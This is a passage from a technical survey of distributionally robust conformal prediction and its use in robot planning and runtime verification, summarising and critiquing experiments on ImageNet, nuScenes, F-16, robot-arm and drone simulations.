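| DRO, smaller radius | 90.6% (2.3) | 88.7% (1.97) | 92.9% (24.9 m) |
| DRO, larger radius | 96.5% (63.1) | 95.5% (2.38) | 100% (26.9 m) |

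The exact rule leaves no margin, so its results slightly below 90% are within measurement error. On nuScenes, DRO did about as well as conformal prediction. On ImageNet, a radius of 0.03 gave the set of all 1,000 labels in 6% of draws, which raised the average set size from 3.0 to 63.1. On MMLU, a radius of 0.003 gave all four options in 16% of draws.

The trivial sets arise because the score, which is 1 minus the label's estimated probability, cannot exceed 1. At a threshold of 0.98, the set contains all labels with an estimated probability of at least 2%, and raising the threshold by 0.02 admits every label. The forecast error in meters has no upper limit.

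Level inflation gives the same prediction sets if the user replaces the score with any increasing function of it, because the ranks do not change. The effect of a value shift depends on the score's scale. With the negative logarithm of the probability as the score, adding 0.5 to the threshold would lower the probability cutoff from 2% to 1.2%, and no finite addition could admit labels with zero probability. The poor results of DRO on ImageNet and MMLU are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform with a logarithmic score.

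#### The two corrections under shift

Under a Lévy–Prokhorov shift, both methods must add ε to the threshold and ρ to the level. To allow for sampling error, the conformal version raises the level by a further γ, whereas the DRO version adds $r$ to the value.

On ImageNet images with artificial noise, blur or fog, Long and colleagues set ε = 0.002 and ρ = 0.02. Under Gaussian noise, the coverage of plain conformal prediction fell from 87% at the mildest of five severities to 50% at the strongest. The conformal version with the Hoeffding correction kept its guarantee at the two mildest severities for all three corruptions, then lost coverage gradually. Under mild motion blur, the DRO version reached 90% coverage in 98% of draws, but it returned the trivial set in 34% of draws.

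Raising ε enlarged the image sets much faster than raising ρ, again because the score is bounded. On nuScenes, different combinations of ε and ρ that restored average coverage gave nearly the same region. A user with an unbounded distance score can therefore set ε from the expected movement without worrying much about the balance between ε and ρ.

After calibration on straight driving, the DRO version did better than the conformal version on turning vehicles. It reached 90% coverage in 99.9% of draws with a region 33.1 meters in radius, while the conformal version needed 36.7 meters. Part of that difference probably also comes from Hoeffding's inequality. With ρ = 0.05, the inequality requires using the 985th of 1,000 scores, while the 960th would be enough with exact binomial probabilities.

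Changing the city had much less effect. The 90th percentile of the forecast error was nearly the same in Boston (23.9 meters) and Singapore (23.7 meters), because the error depends on how vehicles move and very little on the city.

### Prediction sets from Wasserstein DRO

Iutzeler and Mazoyer (2025), in *Risk-controlling Prediction with Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use one Wasserstein ball to cover both sampling error and shift. They start from *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021), which computes an upper confidence bound on the loss at every threshold and picks the smallest threshold where the bound is at most α. They replace this bound with the worst-case loss over a ball around the empirical distribution. The ball uses the $W_2$ distance, the square root of the smallest average squared distance that mass has to move.

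If the ball of radius $r_n$ contains $P$ with probability $1-\delta$, a ball of larger radius $r$ also protects against any shift from $P$ to $Q$ with $W_2(P,Q)\le r-r_n$. As more data arrive, $r_n$ shrinks, so the same $r$ protects against larger shifts.

The worst case has an explicit solution when the score is the absolute residual and only the responses can shift. The worst-case shift moves the largest covered residuals just past the threshold. The calculation resembles the one for the $W_1$ threshold of Chen and colleagues, except that each move counts toward the transport budget as the square of its distance, so long moves use up more of it. At α = 0.1, each unit of $W_2$ radius adds at most 3.2 units to the mean of the largest 10% of residuals, compared with 10 units for $W_1$.

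In regressions with 250 calibration points, the DRO intervals were smaller than those from Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities. Iutzeler and Mazoyer did not include the exact binomial rule, which would have been a stronger baseline. They then shifted the inputs by a $W_2$ distance of 0.61. Adding their practical value of 0.89 for $r_n$ gives a required radius of about 1.5. A radius of 1 was enough only without the shift, while a radius of 2 was enough in both cases.

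This agrees only loosely with the theory. The value of $r_n$ comes from a rule of thumb that makes it proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, because the theorem's radius contains unknown constants and shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$ when there are many inputs. That value also applies to the version in which only the answers can change, whereas the simulated shift changed only the inputs.

A more distinctive advantage is that the bound holds for all thresholds and all models at once, so one can train the model and choose the threshold on the same data, which ordinary split conformal prediction does not allow. In a simulation with 200 points, joint training gave a lower miss rate than separate training at every interval width. But the models were often poor predictors, because a miss counts the same however large the error is. Iutzeler and Mazoyer suggest adding the robust miss rate as a penalty to ordinary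 training instead of minimizing it alone.

### A neighborhood built from prediction sets

Conversely, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Conformal-DRO*, use conformal sets to construct the neighborhood for a decision problem. They assume that every case has its own outcome distribution. For example, two patients with the same records may respond differently to a drug because of an unrecorded disease subtype, and a doctor observes only one outcome for each. More data would reveal the average of these distributions but not the one that applies to the next patient.

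Let $C_\gamma(x)$ be a conformal set with error rate γ, and let $Q$ be the next case's own distribution. The probability that $Q$ assigns outside the set is the chance of a miss for that case. Its average over cases is at most γ, so the ratio

$$\frac{1-Q(C_\gamma(x))}{\gamma}$$

has an average of at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the ratio exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most δ. The neighborhood consists of all distributions whose ratio is at most $1/\delta$, and it contains the next case's distribution with probability at least $1-\delta$. With γ = 0.05 and δ = 0.2, these are the distributions that put at most 25% of their probability outside the 95% set.

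If a decision's loss is at most 10 inside that set and at most 100 outside it, its worst-case expected loss is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 100 = 32.5. Using several values of γ gives nested sets, which describe the possible distributions more finely. Finding the worst case then means solving a small linear program over the probabilities of the layers between the sets, and at least one worst-case distribution has no more than two outcomes. If the loss has no upper limit outside the largest set, the worst-case expected loss can be infinite.

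Zhang and Zhu tested the method on a stocking problem with two products and limited capacity, where an unobserved event changes demand. They aimed for 80% confidence and repeated the experiment ten times. The comparison methods, ordinary stochastic optimization and Wasserstein DRO, were given the exact average demand distribution. The last column of the table shows how often the actual expected cost stayed within the method's stated limit.

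| Method | Regret | Neighborhood contains the true distribution | Cost within limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic optimization | 0.848 | – | 80.4% |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.853 | 34.5% | 84.9% |
| Conformal-DRO, one set | 1.616 | 92.7% | 100% |
| Conformal-DRO, eight sets | 1.319 | 94.5% | 100% |

Conformal-DRO was the only method whose neighborhood reliably contained the next distribution, but its regret was more than 50% higher. The two simpler methods also kept the cost within the limit at least 80% of the time, though with no guarantee of doing so elsewhere. Judging by this experiment, the simpler methods are better for a user who cares only about cost.

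The guarantee of Conformal-DRO requires past and future cases to be exchangeable, so it does not cover a shift in the population of cases. Robust conformal sets could extend it to such shifts. If $C_\gamma(x)$ has a miss rate of at most γ under every distribution in a divergence ball, the average ratio stays at or below 1 under each of them, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

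## Use in robot planning and runtime verification

A simulator can produce thousands of robot runs in a day, while the deployed robot provides few. But the simulator's friction, sensor noise and pedestrians differ from the real ones. Researchers in robotics and control therefore calibrate on simulated or past runs and use a robust threshold to extend the coverage guarantee to the environment where the robot will operate. Adaptive methods, which adjust the threshold as errors occur, guarantee only average coverage over time, which is not enough if a single miss can lead to a collision.

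### One score for a whole trajectory

A planner avoiding a pedestrian needs a region for the pedestrian's position at every time step, and all these regions must be correct simultaneously. One approach gives each region its own threshold and divides the error rate among them. In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) explain why this is too conservative. With 50 time steps, 10 state variables and α = 0.05, for example, each threshold gets an error rate of 0.0001. Finite thresholds then require at least 9,999 calibration trajectories, even without a shift, and a total variation radius below 0.0001.

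Newer methods use the largest scaled prediction error over the whole horizon as the score:

$$S = \max_{1\le t\le H} \frac{\|y_t-\hat y_t\|}{\sigma_t}.$$

Here $\hat y_t$ is the predicted position at step $t$, and $\sigma_t$ is a scale factor from separate data, such as the largest training error at that step. If $S \le \hat q$, every error up to step $H$ is at most $\hat q\,\sigma_t$, so one threshold covers the whole trajectory at error rate α, without dividing α among the steps. Suppose $\sigma_t$ is 0.5 meters one second ahead and 2 meters four seconds ahead. A threshold of 1.2 then gives margins of 0.6 and 2.4 meters, which the planner adds to the distance it keeps from the predicted positions. With several pedestrians, the maximum is over all pedestrians as well as all steps.

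Hashemi and colleagues use a score of this kind for reachability analysis, which finds the states a system could reach. They train a neural network to imitate the simulator, compute the states that the network can reach, and enlarge this set by the margins. With a robust threshold, the enlarged set contains the whole trajectory with probability at least $1-\alpha$ for every shift in an f-divergence ball, whose radius the user must supply.

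### Checking a requirement during operation

Runtime verification predicts whether a running system will meet a requirement. In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) consider requirements written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the altitude always stays above 60 feet".

The logic also gives each trajectory a number, called its robustness. A positive value means that the trajectory satisfies the requirement, and a larger value means that it does so by a wider margin. For the altitude at one moment, the robustness is the altitude minus 60. "Always" takes the smallest value over time, "eventually" takes the largest, and "and" takes the smaller of two values. The check then works as follows:

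1. For each calibration trajectory, predict the later part from the earlier part.
2. Take as the score the predicted robustness minus the true robustness.
3. Compute the robust threshold from these scores.
4. During operation, predict the rest of the current trajectory and subtract the threshold from its predicted robustness.

The monitor certifies the run if the predicted robustness minus the threshold is positive. For example, if the predicted lowest altitude is 75 feet, the predicted robustness is 15. Subtracting a threshold of 9 leaves 6, so the monitor certifies the run.

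Zhao and colleagues interpret a positive remainder as satisfaction with probability at least $1-\alpha$, but this holds only on average over all runs. For every shift in the ball, at most a fraction $\alpha$ of all runs can be certified by a positive remainder and then violate the requirement. The failure rate among certified runs can exceed $\alpha$. If $\alpha = 0.2$ and half of the runs are certified, up to 40% of the certified runs could fail. The guarantee also covers only one check at a fixed time. A monitor that repeats the check every second needs a score that takes the maximum over all checks.

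The first test used one simulated F-16 flight and a target coverage of 80%. The researchers added independent noise to the altitude at each time step, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for testing. After 100 time steps, a recurrent neural network predicted the next five. A total variation radius of 0.142 raised the quantile level from 0.8 to 0.942, which moved the threshold from the 1,601st to the 1,885th of 2,000 scores. Over 50 repetitions with 100 test flights each, only the robust version reached the target.

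The second test used a simulated Franka robot arm, which had to carry a small box to a target and bring it near a human inspector on the way, moving slowly while it was close. The test runs shifted the range of the box's starting positions by one centimeter along both axes. The total variation radius was 0.051, which raised the threshold from the 1,201st to the 1,278th of 1,500 scores.

A second algorithm also shows which part of a requirement is at risk, and when. It computes a lower bound for every elementary condition at every future time step and combines the bounds by the rules of the logic, which makes it more conservative than the first. On the F-16 it reached 80% coverage even without the robust correction, and on the robot arm its coverage was above the target.

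In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extend both algorithms to groups of robots. Their logic can express, for instance, that a drone must always have a fast enough connection to some drone below 50 meters, which can reach an observer on the ground. They simulated swarms of five, seven and ten drones and lowered the reference speed from 6 to 5.9 for the test runs.

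One experiment with five drones compared three trajectory predictors on 100 test runs each, with a coverage target of 70% and a total variation radius of 0.217. The direct algorithm's coverage was 78%, 69% and 87%, and the 69% is well within sampling error of the target. The algorithm with explanations covered all 100 runs with every predictor, so its bounds were much lower than the target required. With ten drones, one version of it took 7.8 seconds per run, compared with 0.09 seconds for the direct algorithm.

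### The distance between simulator and reality

To choose the radius, Zhao and colleagues computed the scores of 800 to 1,000 runs from each environment. They estimated the total variation distance by smoothing both samples into densities and integrating half the absolute difference between them. They say that these estimates serve only to validate the algorithms, and that in practice the radius is a tuning parameter.

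A user with 800 runs from the real system would do better to calibrate on them directly. For the robot arm, the test runs also came from the same pool of 934 shifted runs as those used for the estimate. The experiments are therefore evidence that the method works with a suitable radius, but not that a user could find that radius before deployment.

The estimates are also uncertain. With 800 runs from each environment, the true gap between the two distribution functions could be up to 0.10 larger than the observed gap at 95% confidence, by the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. This margin is twice the radius estimated for the robot arm. In the drone experiments, the same change of speed gave estimates of 0.140, 0.077 and 0.145 for five, seven and ten drones, and some of this variation may be noise.

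Both verification papers assume a bound on the shift in trajectories but estimate the shift in the scores. Bounding the score shift is enough for the guarantee, and that shift can be far smaller. In the F-16 example, the noise affects 106 time steps, and the total variation distance between the trajectory distributions is about 0.74. At α = 0.2, a radius of 0.74 would make the threshold infinite, but the threshold stays finite with the estimate of 0.142 for the scores.

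For the robot arm, one can derive a radius without test runs. The starting positions fill a square with sides of 20 centimeters, and shifting the square by one centimeter along both axes leaves it overlapping 90.25% of the original. If nothing else changes, the total variation distance between the trajectory distributions is 0.0975 (ignoring the failed grasps, which the researchers discarded). This distance is a valid radius and gives a level of 0.8975. A shift of just over two centimeters along both axes would push the distance above the limit of 0.2.

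All these experiments used simulations for both environments, so they do not show how large the radius would have to be for a real aircraft, robot arm or drone.

### Generating calibration data for the current environment

Rahaman and colleagues reduce the radius by moving the center of the ball closer to the current environment. They assume that an observable quantity, such as traffic density or visibility, describes how the environment has changed. A diffusion model, a type of generative neural network, learns from several past environments how the data depend on this quantity. During operation, the robot measures the quantity and the model generates matching calibration data. The ball then only has to cover the difference between the generated and the true scores.

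The model can generate whole trajectories or, more quickly, only prediction errors. At every step, the planner computes robust margins from the generated data and plans a few steps ahead. The theory allows f-divergence and Lévy–Prokhorov neighborhoods, while the experiments use $W_\infty$. The safety guarantee assumes that the planner always finds a feasible plan, which becomes harder as the margins grow.

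The experiments simulated a vehicle in a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles. There were ten environments, each with the obstacles' destinations shifted farther sideways than in the last. The diffusion model was trained on five and the other five were held out. The observable quantity was the obstacles' average sideways speed, and the target was 90%.

Plans made once at the start often led to collisions when the calibration set was fixed and there was no robust correction. Using generated data without the correction also led to some collisions. With the correction, the vehicle was almost always safe and coverage reached 90% in all ten environments. Replanning at every step prevented many collisions even when coverage was too low, so collision rates alone would have made the uncorrected margins look better than they were.

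One of the two robust versions estimated the radius from test data. The other computed a theoretical bound on the diffusion model's $W_2$ error and used it as a $W_\infty$ radius. But a $W_2$ distance of $w$ allows a few scores to move much farther than $w$. A Lévy–Prokhorov neighborhood with ε = $5w$ and ρ = 0.04 would solve this problem, because at most $1/25$ of the mass can move farther than $5w$.

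Planning took about 0.04 seconds per step, and less than 0.5 seconds when the model also generated 500 to 1,000 samples. The paper describes this as fast enough for real-time use, but the simulated vehicle's time step was only 0.125 seconds.

### Robust chance constraints

The conformal predictive programming of Zhao and colleagues finds the decision $x$ that minimizes an objective while satisfying $f(x, Y) \le 0$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$, where $Y$ is random. The robust version requires this for every distribution of $Y$ in an f-divergence ball. It uses a first sample to minimize the objective over all $x$ for which the quantile of $f(x, Y)$ at the raised level is at most zero. It then computes the robust threshold of $f(x, Y)$ from a second sample. If this threshold is positive, the method guarantees only the looser constraint that $f(x, Y)$ is at most the threshold.

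In the paper's example, a simulated robot moved in a plane for five steps and had to end within a distance of 1 from a target. The motion noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 in the samples and 0.013 in the test. Over 100 repetitions with a goal of 90%, the ordinary threshold held in 80% of cases and the robust one in 96%.

The paper sets the KL radius to 0.079 and presents this as the divergence between the two noise distributions. But the noise has 20 independent components, each contributing 0.083, so the divergence is 1.65. With 200 calibration points, any radius above 0.21 gives an infinite threshold.

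The radius of 0.079 still worked because the score reflects only part of the noise. The optimal plan stops near the edge of the target region, where the score depends almost entirely on how far the robot travels toward the target. The KL divergence between the score distributions is therefore only about 0.083, slightly more than the assumed radius.

### When the plan changes the environment

If a car slows down, a pedestrian may decide to cross. A new plan can therefore invalidate the predictions it was based on, even if the simulator is perfect.

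Rahaman and colleagues leave distribution shifts caused by the robot's own behavior to future work. Conformal predictive programming assumes that the decision does not affect the distribution of $Y$, which is reasonable for sensor noise but not for pedestrians, whose movements may depend on the robot's. Runtime verification is less affected by this problem because its calibration trajectories already include the system's own controller and the reactions to it. But if an alarm makes the controller brake, the rest of the run follows a different distribution from the calibration trajectories.

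Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, address the problem directly. They assume a limit on how strongly others react to a change of plan. If the plan changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ and everyone's intentions stay the same, the other agents' positions satisfy

$$\max_t \|y_t(\pi') - y_t(\pi)\| \;\le\; \beta\,\|\pi'-\pi\|_\infty,$$

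where the norm on the right is the largest change in the control input at any step. As with adversarially perturbed inputs, the new trajectories therefore lie in a $W_\infty$ ball around the old ones, and adding its radius, the right-hand side, to the threshold restores the guarantee. The method proceeds in rounds:

1. Start with a margin that is known to be safe, say 2 meters, and compute a plan.
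2. Run the plan many times and calibrate on the observed trajectories.
3. Compute a new margin from the calibrated threshold plus an allowance for the next change of plan.
4. Update the plan and repeat.

The paper gives conditions under which the margins and plans converge, and demonstrates the method on a car with a pedestrian and on a quadcopter. Each plan is a fixed sequence of controls, so the robot does not react during a run. Each round needs at least 150 calibration runs for 90% coverage at 95% confidence.

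The constant β is the hardest part to justify. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive it from Lipschitz constants of the robot's motion and the other agents' behavior, and it can grow quickly with the horizon. Suppose a unit change in the control shifts a pedestrian by up to 0.1 meters at each step. If these shifts only add up, β is 2 after 20 steps and 5 after 50. If each shift also grows by 10% per step, β is 5.7 after 20 steps and 116 after 50.

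Some reactions have no Lipschitz constant. For example, a small change in the car's speed can make a pedestrian cross instead of wait. A Lévy–Prokhorov neighborhood could allow a fraction ρ of pedestrians to change their decision, but the user would need to know an upper bound on that fraction. The first round also depends on outside knowledge, because nobody has yet observed how pedestrians react to the first plan.
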